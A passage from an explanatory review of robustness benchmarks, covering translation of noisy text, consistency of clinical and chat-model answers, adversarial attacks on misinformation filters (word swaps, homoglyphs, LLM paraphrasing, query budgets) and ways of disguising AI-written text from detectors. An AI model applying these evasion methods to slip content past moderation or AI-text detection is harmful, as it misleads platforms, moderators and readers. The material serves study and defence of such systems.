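- faulty grammar, such as "a tons of"
- slang, such as "tbh" or the French "chais pas" ("dunno")
- code-switching, which means mixing languages, as in "This is so kawaii" (Japanese for "cute")
- swear words

Eleven teams sent in 23 entries. The organisers scored them with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a professional translation.

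| Direction | Baseline | Best entry | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 25.6 | 47.9 | 22.3 |
| English to French | 22.1 | 41.4 | 19.3 |
| Japanese to English | 5.8 | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| English to Japanese | 8.4 | 17.7 | 9.3 |

All four of the best entries came from Naver Labs Europe, a corporate research laboratory. Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, took several measures:

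- They removed faulty sentence pairs from the training data, such as those in the wrong language or with very different lengths. This alone added more than 5 points and made the system much less likely to invent text.
- They converted all text to lower case and recorded the capitals in separate tags, so that the system could recognise a word even when someone wrote it in capitals.
- They replaced emojis with a placeholder.
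- They added typical spelling mistakes to a copy of the training data and labelled that copy as noisy.
- They made extra training pairs by machine-translating real comments from the target language back into the source language.
- They combined the predictions of four to six models.

Li and colleagues note that the team did not measure in detail how much each of its methods for handling noise contributed. The gains over the baseline don't show this either, because much of the improvement came from better translation in general. The general model from Charles University in Prague was already more than 10 points above the baseline before the team adapted it to Reddit, which added only about 2 more. The contest also had no cleaned-up version of the same comments, so it could not show how many points systems lost because of slang and typos.

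Professional translators also rated the entries, and their ratings mostly matched the BLEU scores. The exception was English to Japanese, where they preferred the system from the Japanese company NTT, which was better at producing casual expressions.

### Catastrophic translation errors

*Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a harder second edition, with 59 submissions. This time the teams did not know in advance what kinds of text they would have to translate. Human raters also looked for catastrophic errors, which critically change the meaning, for example by introducing abuse or a safety risk, getting a name or number wrong, dropping a "not", or turning praise into criticism. Facebook's 2017 translation of a "Good morning" post as "Attack them" would clearly count as one.

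BLEU is poor at detecting these errors. If a translation of a 20-word sentence leaves out "not", nearly all the other words still match. On Japanese Reddit comments, one commercial online system tied for first place on BLEU but had the lowest human rating.

For each system and test set, three raters judged 400 translations. They did not know which translations came from a machine and which from a professional. The table shows the share of sentences with at least one catastrophic error:

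| Text | Direction | Systems | Human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors' comments | English to German | 49–76% | 23% |
| Wikipedia editors' comments | English to Japanese | 51–70% | 23% |
| Reddit comments | Japanese to English | 45–51% | 18% |
| Reddit comments | English to Japanese | 36–49% | 16% |
| Sentences that volunteers read aloud | German to English | 6–15% | 4% |

Raters marked nearly a quarter of the professional translations as containing a catastrophic error, which is hard to believe. Specia and colleagues suspect that raters misunderstood the guidelines, for example by flagging an abusive translation even when the original was just as abusive. "Other" was the largest category of error in every language pair, and it included translations that had copied the source text. But the raters did not know who had produced each translation, so they had no obvious reason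 to be stricter with machines. Even the best system in each row had at least one and a half times the human error rate.

The Wikipedia figures are also a poor guide to how systems handle ordinary comments. The organisers included many abusive comments, ran the comments through their own translation system, and favoured those that showed signs of error, such as a swear word that appeared only in the translation. Nobody wrote the comments to fool a machine, but the organisers searched for difficult ones, so the test set falls between noise and attack. As with benchmarks built to fool one model, the selected comments may also have been harder for systems similar to the one the organisers used.

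Only two teams, Naver Labs and the French laboratory LIMSI, did much specifically to improve robustness, and both added artificial noise to their training data. Naver Labs found that this helped with noisy text but not with unfamiliar subjects or styles, and LIMSI got better results from other data. Earlier research that Li and colleagues cite also found that training on artificial noise does not automatically help with real mistakes. A program that swaps letters at random produces many errors that people rarely make.

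A small amount of relevant data was more useful. In a second phase, the organisers released 10,000 sentence pairs for each language pair, drawn from one of the test sources. Naver Labs, the only team to use them, then came first or tied for first on BLEU in all four directions it entered, including on Wikipedia comments, although its extra English-Japanese examples came from Reddit.

These systems predate today's large language models, so their error rates are out of date. The contest still shows that a good average score can hide a few very harmful mistakes.

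### Statements about clinical trials

A system can also fail because it pays too much attention to wording. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) tested this with reports of breast cancer trials. Systems had to decide whether a report supported or contradicted a statement. The organisers made 5,000 altered test statements from 500 originals, mostly by having ChatGPT rewrite them and people correct the results. They kept the types of alteration secret until the test was over.

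One report supports the statement "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days." If the statement says "2 weeks" instead, the answer should stay the same. If it says "3 hours", the answer should change. The contest had a measure for each case:

*consistency = answers that stayed the same ÷ statements whose right answer stayed the same*

*faithfulness = answers that changed ÷ statements whose right answer changed*

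Faithfulness counts only statements whose original version the system judged correctly. Consistency has no such condition, so a system that wrongly rejects a statement whether it uses "14 days" or "2 weeks" is still consistent.

Neither faithfulness nor consistency is very informative alone. A system that never changes its answer has perfect consistency and zero faithfulness. A system that answers "contradicted" whenever the wording looks unfamiliar would score very well on faithfulness, because most of the alterations used to measure it turned a supported statement into a contradicted one. That system would score lower on consistency because it would also reject correct paraphrases.

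The organisers calculated ordinary F1 on the unaltered statements. These are some of the 25 systems they analysed:

| System | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Lisbon Computational Linguists | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| NYCU-NLP | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| YNU-HPCC | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| IITK | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
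| Concordia University | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The two systems that tied for first on F1 did not lead in faithfulness or consistency. Liu and Thoma (2024) report in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* that their system, one of the two, came third in faithfulness and twelfth in consistency on the full leaderboard. It wrote out its reasoning several times and took a majority vote on the answer, which raised each of the three scores by about one point compared with reasoning once.

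Concordia's system is the most extreme case, changing its answer for 3% of the statements where it should have and 61% of those where it should not have. This could not be inferred from its F1, since two other systems with the same F1 had faithfulness scores of 0.50 and 0.59.

The type of model also mattered, mainly for faithfulness. Two entries based on GPT-4 averaged 0.91 on faithfulness, while five based on DeBERTa, a much smaller model, averaged 0.76. Their average F1 scores were nearly the same (0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for DeBERTa), and so was their consistency. Jullien and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had fit the training data too closely.

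Across all 25 systems, those with a higher F1 tended to be more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Among the ten with the highest F1, the correlation was −0.12. Jullien and colleagues offer several explanations, including that teams neglected consistency while they pursued F1. But the ten systems' F1 scores are within 5 points of each other, and with 500 test statements, chance alone could easily move a score by 2 points. The correlation among them is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion.

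On average, the systems scored 0.72 on faithfulness and 0.67 on consistency, so they handled harmless rewording slightly worse than real changes of meaning. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in the team's 2024 entry, which relied on shortcuts most often when the meaning had not changed.

The test itself may account for some of these failures. Nearly half of the alterations meant to preserve the meaning added a medical definition to the statement, such as an explanation of "lacks energy". The organisers treat these definitions as true and irrelevant to the answer. A strict reader could object that the trial report does not support the definition, and so does not support the whole statement.

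Several teams guessed which alterations the organisers might make and trained their systems on similar ones. Systems with extra training data of any kind scored an average of 13 points higher on faithfulness, but Jullien and colleagues doubt that those trained on such alterations would do as well on new ones.

### Does a chat model give everyone the same answer?

Unlike translation and clinical statements, a request for advice usually has no answer that people can check, so organisers can only compare a model's answers with each other. ELOQUENT, which also runs the Voight-Kampff task on disguising AI-written text, has done this since 2024. Its organisers want chat models to match a user's style but worry that people who speak or write differently may also get different information.

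For the first edition, described in *ELOQUENT 2024*, Sahlgren, Karlgren and colleagues (2024) prepared 15 sets of similar prompts that varied in politeness, spelling, vocabulary or dialect. Four of the 29 registered teams took part and tested five models. GPT-4-turbo then rated the similarity of each model's answers from 0 to 5.

In one set, the user asks for the rules of football, to play with friends from "college" or "university". Four of the five models explained American football for "college" and soccer for "university". A British college student would get the wrong sport, but "college" is a reasonable clue that someone is American, and a person might have made the same guess. Most models gave similar answers to a request for an advertisement for a game of Dungeons & Dragons, whether the wording was plain, very polite or in dialect.

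Some of the prompts differed in meaning. One set asked what to do about PTSD, ADHD, distress or anger after an encounter with a colleague, and every model scored 1 out of 5 on it. These problems call for different advice, so a high score would have been more worrying than a low one.

GPT-4-turbo had the highest total, 56 out of 75, while the others scored between 41 and 45. It was also the judge, and may have recognised similarity more easily in its own answers. Sahlgren and colleagues repeated the judging with slightly different instructions and other OpenAI models and got fairly stable scores, but they did not compare the scores with human ratings.

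The 2025 edition moved from style to values and culture. *Overview and Joint Report of the Robustness and Consistency Task* (Karlgren, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 questions in 15 languages. Four teams tested seven models under 35 conditions, which differed in model, language or style.

Two of the questions were identical except for gender. In both, a partner has taken the user's car keys, won't let the user meet friends alone, and now wants to get married. Warnings of danger appeared in 14 answers when the partner was a boyfriend and 4 when the partner was a girlfriend. Ten answers suggested leaving the boyfriend, compared with 7 for the girlfriend.

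The language of the question also affected the answers. When asked in Danish, Finnish or Swedish to list ten vegetables, models always included potatoes, but in English they did so only if they had also been trained for a Nordic language. Such differences may be helpful. It is harder to justify that Llama 3.3, when advising on personal problems, gave the user's own well-being more weight in some languages than in others.

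A team from the University of Amsterdam rewrote each English question in nine styles, including polite, aggressive and jargon-heavy, and gave the questions to GPT-4.1. The model rated the rewritten questions 4.3 to 5.0 out of 5 for similarity to the originals, but rated its answers to them only 3.1 to 3.7 for similarity to its original answers. When the team asked it to rank six social values, such as safety and equality, most styles changed the order.

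These scores probably overstate the effect of style. Chat models often give different answers to the same question, and the report doesn't include a score for two answers to the original question. If two such answers scored 3.7, most of the apparent effect would disappear. Some styles also changed the task, since a prompt that asks for a quick reaction calls for a different answer from one that asks for careful thought.

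In the 2026 edition, ELOQUENT's *Cultural Robustness and Diversity* (2026) separates helpful variation from unwanted variation by using two kinds of question in 22 languages. The first kind doesn't specify a country, such as a question about what to give a child for breakfast, and the answer should vary with the language. The second kind adds a cultural setting, such as a family that lives in Austria and wants to eat like the locals, and the answer should be the same in every language. The final score multiplies diversity on the first kind by consistency on the second, so a model that gives the same answers to the first kind in every language scores poorly.

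The formula does not measure whether answers are right, so a model could score well by giving varied but wrong answers to the open questions and repeating the same mistake about Austria in every language.

### How much does language matter in newer models?

Other 2026 studies disagree about how much the language of a question matters, partly because they measure different things. *Same question, different history* (2026) examines which people models name when several have a claim to credit. When models could answer freely, the odds that they named a claimant were three times as high in the language associated with that person as in other languages. A model that named someone half the time in other languages would do so about three quarters of the time in the associated language.

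*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared local languages with English in seven countries and found almost no average difference, with models scoring 47.5% for cultural sensitivity either way. But the results varied by country. Models scored higher in the local language for France, Germany and Spain, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and higher in English for India, Japan, Korea and Türkiye, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. One possible reason is that much of the detailed writing about non-European societies is in English. With so few countries and such small differences, the regional pattern is only suggestive.

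*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude in six languages and found that the subject also mattered. The model used cultural knowledge more reliably in stories and in referrals to crisis services than in questions about ceremonies and rituals.

### Why harmless changes can cause errors

Zhou and colleagues looked for a cause inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen-3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. They took 200 examples from each of several classification tasks and altered each example in 200 random ways that would not change its meaning for a human reader.

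One might expect random typos to push a model's scores up as often as down. Zhou and colleagues found that they often push them in one direction. If *M(x)* is the model's score for the original prompt *x*, and *δ* is a random change, this shift is

*bias = average of M(x + δ) − M(x)*.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above zero. A clean prompt scores 1, but typos lower the score by 1.5 on average, so its misspelt version typically scores −0.5 and gets a "no". Making the model less sensitive to individual typos won't solve the problem if the average shift remains. Adding 1.5 to every score would typically correct the answer to this prompt without retraining the whole model.

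Adding a constant to the scores does not always correct for typos. If typos lower the scores of prompts whose correct answer is "yes" and raise those of prompts whose correct answer is "no", any constant that helps one group harms the other. In some tasks, the random changes improved accuracy, so there was no loss to correct.

Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the models did well with clean prompts and lost more than 1% with altered ones. Their results therefore help explain the problem but do not show how common it is. The models are also much smaller than the leading ones, though *Humanity's First Exam* showed that the leading models are not perfectly consistent either.

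The correction deals with the average effect of random changes. It offers little protection against someone who tries many changes and keeps the most damaging one.

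## How easily can misinformation filters be evaded?

Someone whose post a filter rejects can change a few words and try again. The BODEGA benchmark and the contest built on it, InCrediblAE (Task 6 of CheckThat! 2024), measured how often this works against misinformation detectors. With unlimited attempts, the best attacks changed nearly every decision. But many of the altered texts no longer meant the same thing, and attacks succeeded far less often in a later test that allowed only 50 attempts per text.

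### Five problems and three victim systems

BODEGA covers four problems, and the contest added a fifth, on COVID-19:

| Problem | What the system reads | What it should flag | Texts to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | A news article | Articles from strongly partisan websites | 400 |
| Propaganda | One sentence from an article | Sentences that use any of 14 techniques, such as name-calling | 416 |
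| False claims | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | Claims that the evidence refutes | 405 |
| Rumours | A Twitter thread | Threads that start from an unreliable source | 415 |
| COVID-19 | A tweet and a known false claim | Tweets that support the false claim | 595 |

Some of the text these systems should flag is true. In the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues explain that journalists rated whole websites for bias, so a fair article from a partisan site still counts as unreliable. The system can't look anything up, so it has to rely on writing style. A propagandistic sentence can be accurate, and some rumours turn out to be true.

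The contest had three victim systems for each problem. The first was a BiLSTM, a small neural network that the organisers trained from scratch. The second was BERT, a language model from 2018 that they adapted to each problem. The third was RoBERTa, a similar model to BERT, which the organisers revealed only a week before the deadline.

RoBERTa had received adversarial training. The organisers first trained it on ordinary texts, then attacked those texts with BERT-ATTACK, an older method that replaces words with ones BERT suggests. Finally, they trained RoBERTa again on a mixture of the ordinary texts and the successful attacks.

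Participants could send as many queries as they liked, and they saw each system's numerical score as well as its verdict. Real platforms rarely give users this much information.

Some of the systems were not very accurate even on ordinary text. BERT had an F1 score of 0.94 for detecting false claims but only 0.64 for detecting propaganda. The contest counted any changed decision as a success, so some successful attacks on the propaganda system must have corrected its mistakes.

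### Replacing words and characters

One example sentence in BODEGA begins "Despite the hysteria of the left". The BiLSTM classified it as propaganda with 95% confidence. BERT-ATTACK tried 26 versions and changed the label to "not propaganda" by replacing "Despite" with "Given", although the BiLSTM's confidence in the new label was only 55%. The new sentence is just as hostile to "the left", but its logic has changed.

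Six teams entered the contest. In their report on it, Przybyła and colleagues describe three that mainly replaced words:

- **OpenFact** combined several attack methods, so that if one failed, another took over.
- **TextTrojaners** used a language model to suggest replacements and kept several promising versions at each step instead of only the best one. Its method, BeamAttack, could also delete words.
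- **Palöri** estimated which words mattered most and replaced those first.

Two teams changed characters. SINAI replaced letters with homoglyphs (lookalike characters). TurQUaz used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the most promising versions of a text, and had the most success with homoglyphs and extra spaces inside words. The sixth team, MMU_NLP, tried both approaches and had more success changing characters.

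TurQUaz also asked two large language models, Llama 3 and Mistral, to paraphrase texts or suggest changes. Neither did as well as the genetic algorithm.

### The automatic ranking

The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score, which combines success with similarity to the original text. They also ran two older attacks for comparison. The last column gives the lowest and highest average number of queries per text across the 15 combinations of problem and victim.

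| Attack | Main change | Average score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 0.7458 | Unknown |
| TextTrojaners | Words | 0.7074 | 499–15,458 |
| TurQUaz | Characters | 0.4859 | 39–471 |
| Palöri | Words | 0.4776 | 52–1,513 |
| BERT-ATTACK (older) | Words | 0.4261 | 61–1,782 |
| MMU_NLP | Both | 0.3848 | 142–2,894 |
| SINAI | Characters | 0.3507 | 32–507 |
| DeepWordBug (older) | Characters | 0.2682 | 27–396 |

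TextTrojaners changed an average of 97% of decisions across the 15 combinations, compared with 94% for OpenFact and 41% for SINAI. OpenFact still came first because its texts stayed closer to the originals.

Rumours were the hardest to disguise. No team changed more than 80% of BERT's decisions on them, and TextTrojaners needed more than 10,000 queries per text for its attacks. The BODEGA paper suggests that this is because a thread contains many posts, each with some sign of the story's credibility, so an attacker may have to change several of them.

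### What adversarial training prevented

The adversarially trained RoBERTa resisted some attacks much better than BERT did, but not the two strongest. These are the shares of decisions that each attack changed:

| Attack | Propaganda: BERT | Propaganda: RoBERTa | Biased news: BERT | Biased news: RoBERTa | False claims: BERT | False claims: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 70% | 32% | 96% | 67% | 77% | 79% |
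| TurQUaz | 68% | 26% | 84% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Palöri | 97% | 54% | 96% | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| SINAI | 43% | 31% | 27% | 41% | 97% | 50% |
| OpenFact | 97% | 93% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| TextTrojaners | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RoBERTa was trained on examples from BERT-ATTACK, but on false claims it resisted that attack no better than BERT did. It did much better on propaganda and biased news, including against TurQUaz's character changes, which were not part of its training.

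Attacks that still worked against RoBERTa often needed more queries. On propaganda, TextTrojaners needed 10,287 queries per text against RoBERTa, compared with 4,097 against BERT. The automatic score for similarity in meaning between its texts and the originals also fell, from 0.71 with BERT to 0.55 with RoBERTa. On false claims, however, it needed fewer queries against RoBERTa than against BERT.

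The contest did not include an ordinary RoBERTa, so some of these differences may come from the model rather than the adversarial training. SINAI's results suggest this, because the training examples contained only word replacements, yet SINAI's homoglyphs worked half as often against RoBERTa on false claims and more often on biased news.

### Human readers nearly reverse the ranking

For each team, the organisers took 100 successful attacks on RoBERTa's verdicts about false claims and had people judge whether the meaning had stayed the same. Multiplying a team's success rate by the share of attacks that preserved the meaning gives a rough estimate of how many claims it could disguise without changing what they say:

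| Team | BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Meaning preserved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 0.65 |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 0.62 |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 0.50 |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 0.14 |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 0.11 |
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 0.07 |

TextTrojaners had the best BODEGA score in this setting but the worst result with human readers. Apart from Palöri and TurQUaz, ranking the teams by preserved meaning exactly reverses their order by BODEGA score.

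The teams that replaced words often changed the facts. OpenFact's attacks altered times and places, while TextTrojaners chose words that fitted the surrounding text whether or not they resembled the original word. A system that changes its verdict on such a claim is working correctly, as in the earlier example of a film whose year changed from 1986 to 1987.

The software that measured similarity in meaning detected little of the problem, scoring TextTrojaners 0.84 on average and SINAI 0.89, a far smaller gap than the one people found.

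The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), so their ratings can't settle small differences, but their disagreement can't explain a gap between 7% and 99%. The results for MMU_NLP and TurQUaz are too close to rank with 100 examples per team.

The judges also saw both versions with the differences highlighted. SINAI's 99% therefore shows that people could still read its texts and found the same meaning in them, but not that an ordinary reader would miss the odd letters. The organisers acknowledge that readers may distrust a message that looks strange.

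The check covered only false claims, where small changes matter most, and the results may differ for other problems. The BODEGA researchers found 14 large changes of meaning among 80 high-scoring attacks: eight in rumours, five in false claims, one in biased news and none in propaganda. One strange word in a long article may do little harm to its message, so OpenFact and TextTrojaners might have done much better with human readers on biased news, though nobody checked their attacks there.

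### What if the attacker has only 50 attempts?

Later attacks on the same benchmark confirm that these systems are weak when attempts are unlimited. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends the TextTrojaners method and reports a success rate above 99% across several problems and all three types of victim, including the adversarially trained RoBERTa. It also reports that the texts stayed similar to the originals, but the earlier version had also scored well on automatic measures, so a success rate like this needs a human check.

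A limit on attempts makes much more difference. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) allowed 50 queries per text, based on an estimate that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. It also introduced TREPAT, an attack that uses a language model to rephrase part of the text.

TREPAT has a simple version, which submits the rephrased text as it is, and a full version, which breaks the rephrasing into small changes and tests combinations of them. For example, the model might rewrite "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". The full version can try "surge in", "has caused" and "unease" separately before combining them.

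These are the shares of BERT's decisions that the attacks changed:

| Problem | Average length | BeamAttack, no limit (contest) | BeamAttack, 50 queries | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT simple, 50 queries | TREPAT full, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 99% | 24% | 35% | 56% | 39% |
| False claims | 41 words | 100% | 10% | 31% | 64% | 44% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 80% | 4% | 5% | 17% | 14% |
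| Biased news | 709 words | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 19% |

BeamAttack and BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because they ran out of attempts before finding a combination of words that fooled the filter. BeamAttack was run with reduced settings but not redesigned, so a version built to work with few attempts would probably do better.

TREPAT shows that language models had become useful for this kind of attack, despite TurQUaz's disappointing results. The models were small, at 1 to 9 billion parameters, and no single one was best on all four problems. Changing the style of the text worked particularly well, with informal rewrites most effective for news and encyclopaedia text and formal ones for tweets.

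Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful attacks with those of the best older method in each setting. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's texts closer in meaning to the originals 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the problem. But on false claims, they found the older attacks more natural 60% of the time. The linguists judged only which of two texts was better, so both could still have been too poor to use.

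Some of TREPAT's attacks clearly changed the meaning of the text. In one, the claim was that Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the evidence said that the team had selected him in 2011. The attack removed the team's name from the evidence, so it would be reasonable for a system to stop accepting the claim.

The 50-query test still gave the attacker the system's numerical score, which makes the search easier. But an attacker with several accounts could make more attempts, and one who has attacked the same system before may need fewer. Przybyła and colleagues mention an earlier method of theirs that learns from past attacks, though it may stop working if the platform often updates its filter.

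### Are larger language models harder to fool?

The BODEGA researchers also tested two versions of Gemma, a Google language model from 2024, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They concluded that newer and larger models were often easier to fool than BERT. The largest difference they found was on false claims, where attacks on the larger Gemma were 27% more successful, with a BODEGA score of 0.52 compared with 0.41 for BERT.

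The result depends on the problem and on what the attacker can do. Each figure below is the score of the best attack, so a lower figure means a more robust system:

| Problem | Getting flagged text accepted: BERT | Getting flagged text accepted: Gemma 7B | Any changed decision: BERT | Any changed decision: Gemma 7B | Any change, 50 queries: BERT | Any change, 50 queries: Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
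| Biased news | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| False claims | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Rumours | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Gemma was easier to fool in seven of the 12 comparisons, often by a small margin. It was consistently harder to fool on biased news, and on false claims its 27% disadvantage became an advantage when the attacker had only 50 queries. The BODEGA paper suggests that smaller models may be a better choice where people try to evade a filter. These figures show that a larger model isn't always safer, but they don't support choosing smaller models as a general rule.

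Newer test results are similarly mixed. In *MANTIS* (2026), GPT-5-mini rewrote news articles without changing their main claims. It made fake stories calmer or more like mainstream news or public information, and real stories more emotional, more attention-seeking or more like tabloid articles. Two people checked 60 rewrites, including 30 in Chinese by another model, and agreed that 58 preserved the factual claims.

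The attacker gets only three rewrites per article and no feedback, so this is a much weaker attack than those in InCrediblAE. An attack succeeds if any of the three overturns a verdict that was originally right. BERT had trained on articles from each dataset, while the other models in this table had not:

| System | Political news: accuracy | Political news: verdicts overturned | Celebrity news: accuracy | Celebrity news: verdicts overturned |
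|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87% | 15% | 75% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 21% | 57% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 22% | 54% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 28% | 61% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81% | 25% | 60% | 10% |

The larger Llama was more robust than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen was less robust than its smaller version. On political news, all the large language models were less robust than BERT. On celebrity news, several seem more robust, but their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A system that labels nearly every article "real" will seldom change its answer, so a low figure in the last column does not show that it is a good filter.

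These weaknesses also appear in a recent model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026). But the models had to answer "fake" or "real" in one word, from the text alone. The experiment did not test models that can search for evidence, which have less need to rely on tone.

### Newer defences

A defence against one kind of rewriting may not help much against another. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) focused on changes in emotional tone. In the *MANTIS* experiment, rewriting overturned 9% of the correct verdicts from the paper's detector, AdSent, on political news and 13% on celebrity news. For SheepDog, an earlier defence against changes in writing style, the figures were 16% and 9%.

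One reason filters can be evaded is that different articles are vulnerable to different changes. Of the celebrity stories that Llama 3.1 8B had originally judged correctly, 41 fooled it only after a change of style, 42 only after a change of emotion and 82 only after a change in how the story addressed its readers, so fixing one weakness would leave the others.

The MANTIS defence therefore prepares six rewrites of each training article. At each step, the training program finds the rewrite that the system currently handles worst and trains the system on both that version and the original:

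*total loss = λ × loss on the original + (1 − λ) × loss on the worst rewrite*

Loss measures how wrong the system's answer is, and training tries to reduce it. The weight *λ* was 0.71 for celebrity news and 0.75 for political news, so the original counted for more. The researchers applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with simpler training:

| Training | Political news: verdicts overturned | Celebrity news: verdicts overturned |
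|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 35% |
| Original articles only | 12% | 9% |
| Originals and a random rewrite | 10% | 9% |
| Originals and the worst rewrite | 8% | 5% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on news articles. Choosing the worst rewrite helped further, especially on celebrity news, while random rewrites added little. The political test had only 90 articles, so MANTIS's lead of about one percentage point over AdSent amounts to roughly one article.

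The training and test rewrites also came from the same model and the same instructions, which may have made the test easier. MANTIS's accuracy on political news fell from 94% to between 82% and 89% on four sets of style attacks from the SheepDog research, which were new to the system. AdSent did better on two of the four. When the researchers trained MANTIS on English celebrity news and tested it on Chinese posts, its accuracy was only 61%, and rewrites changed 19% of its correct classifications to incorrect ones.

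Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, apply their defence when a post arrives. A language model writes several new versions of the post with the same meaning, several detectors score each version, and the system combines the scores, giving more weight to those it expects to be reliable. If an attacker has lowered a post's harmfulness score to 0.3 but four new versions each score 0.8, a plain average of the five is 0.7, so the system still flags the post.

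The method works because an adversarial example usually depends on its exact wording, which the rewriting removes. It can be used without knowing whether the attacker changed letters, words or whole sentences. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack on hate speech, rumours and extremist content. However, rewriting every post takes extra computation, and the method assumes that the detectors classify the new versions correctly, which may not be true if they are very sensitive to tone. An attacker who can query the complete system could also search for a post for which the average prediction is wrong.

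Even without a better model, a platform can limit attempts and keep its scores secret, which makes it harder for attackers to find a version that gets through. Przybyła and colleagues also recommend using classifiers to decide what human moderators should look at first, rather than to make the final decision. Moderators would easily spot many of the altered texts, particularly those with garbled words, but only if the system still sends those texts for review.

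## Can detectors of AI-written text cope with disguised text?

Teachers, publishers and websites use detectors to find text written by language models. People can disguise such text as human writing, for example by paraphrasing it, swapping letters or asking the model for an unusual style. Two series of contests have tested detectors on disguised text. The best detectors caught nearly all of it when their builders knew the disguises in advance, but new kinds of disguise often worked.

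### How detectors work

Most detectors in these contests are classifiers trained on labeled examples to tell text written by people from text written by language models. A simple classifier might count words and short phrases, while a more elaborate one adapts a language model such as RoBERTa. Both kinds learn whatever separates the two groups in their training data, which may be a real feature of machine-written text or an accident of how someone collected the examples.

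Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and machine-written text often consists of words that another model would also have thought likely. The usual measure is perplexity:

*perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability of each word*

"Typical" here means the geometric average. If a model gives the next word a typical probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

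Dugan and colleagues used a language model to measure the perplexity, or unpredictability, of texts in RAID, a large benchmark for detectors. Human texts averaged 9.1, compared with 3.4 for ChatGPT and 5.0 for GPT-4. But texts by MPT, an older open model, averaged 14.0, so a detector that flagged only predictable texts would misclassify them as human.

Perplexity also depends on the subject, since an odd topic makes any text harder to predict. The Binoculars detector tries to correct for this with two related models. It divides the text's surprise value under one model by a measure of how surprising each model's predictions are to the other. It needs no labelled examples, and neither it nor a trained classifier relies on a watermark.

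### Easily fooled in 2024, nearly perfect in 2025

Liam Dugan and colleagues released the RAID benchmark in 2024. They took about 2,000 human-written documents in each of eight genres and had 11 language models write counterparts to each one. They then disguised every machine text in 11 ways, which produced more than 10 million documents. The 12 detectors they tested, four of them closed-source, were easy to fool and did poorly on unfamiliar models and genres.

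A contest on the same benchmark in 2025 seemed to show the opposite. Nine teams entered 23 detectors over three months, and the two best teams caught almost everything. The table shows some teams' best entries on disguised text, with the share of machine text they caught at a 5% false positive rate:

| Team | No disguise | Overall, with disguises | Homoglyphs | Paraphrases | Invisible spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
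| Leidos | 99.3% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Pangram | 99.3% | 97.7% | 91.9% | 91.6% | 99.3% |
| USTC-BUPT | 98.1% | 92.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 67.1% |
| MOSAIC | 74.5% | 69.4% | 90.2% | 70.3% | 85.5% |
| 1-800-SHARED-TASKS | 57.1% | 51.4% | 3.0% | 50.6% | 57.1% |

Both results can be true because the 2025 entrants could prepare. The organisers gave them training examples from all 11 models and all eight kinds of text, along with the code for all 11 disguises, so only the test documents themselves were new.

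A lack of this preparation may explain the poor results of the last team in the table, which had not trained its detector on RAID or on disguised text and did not clean up odd characters before making a decision. The detector caught just over half of the ordinary machine texts and almost none of those with homoglyphs. MOSAIC, which compares the predictions of several language models and needs no training examples, did better but was far behind the leaders.

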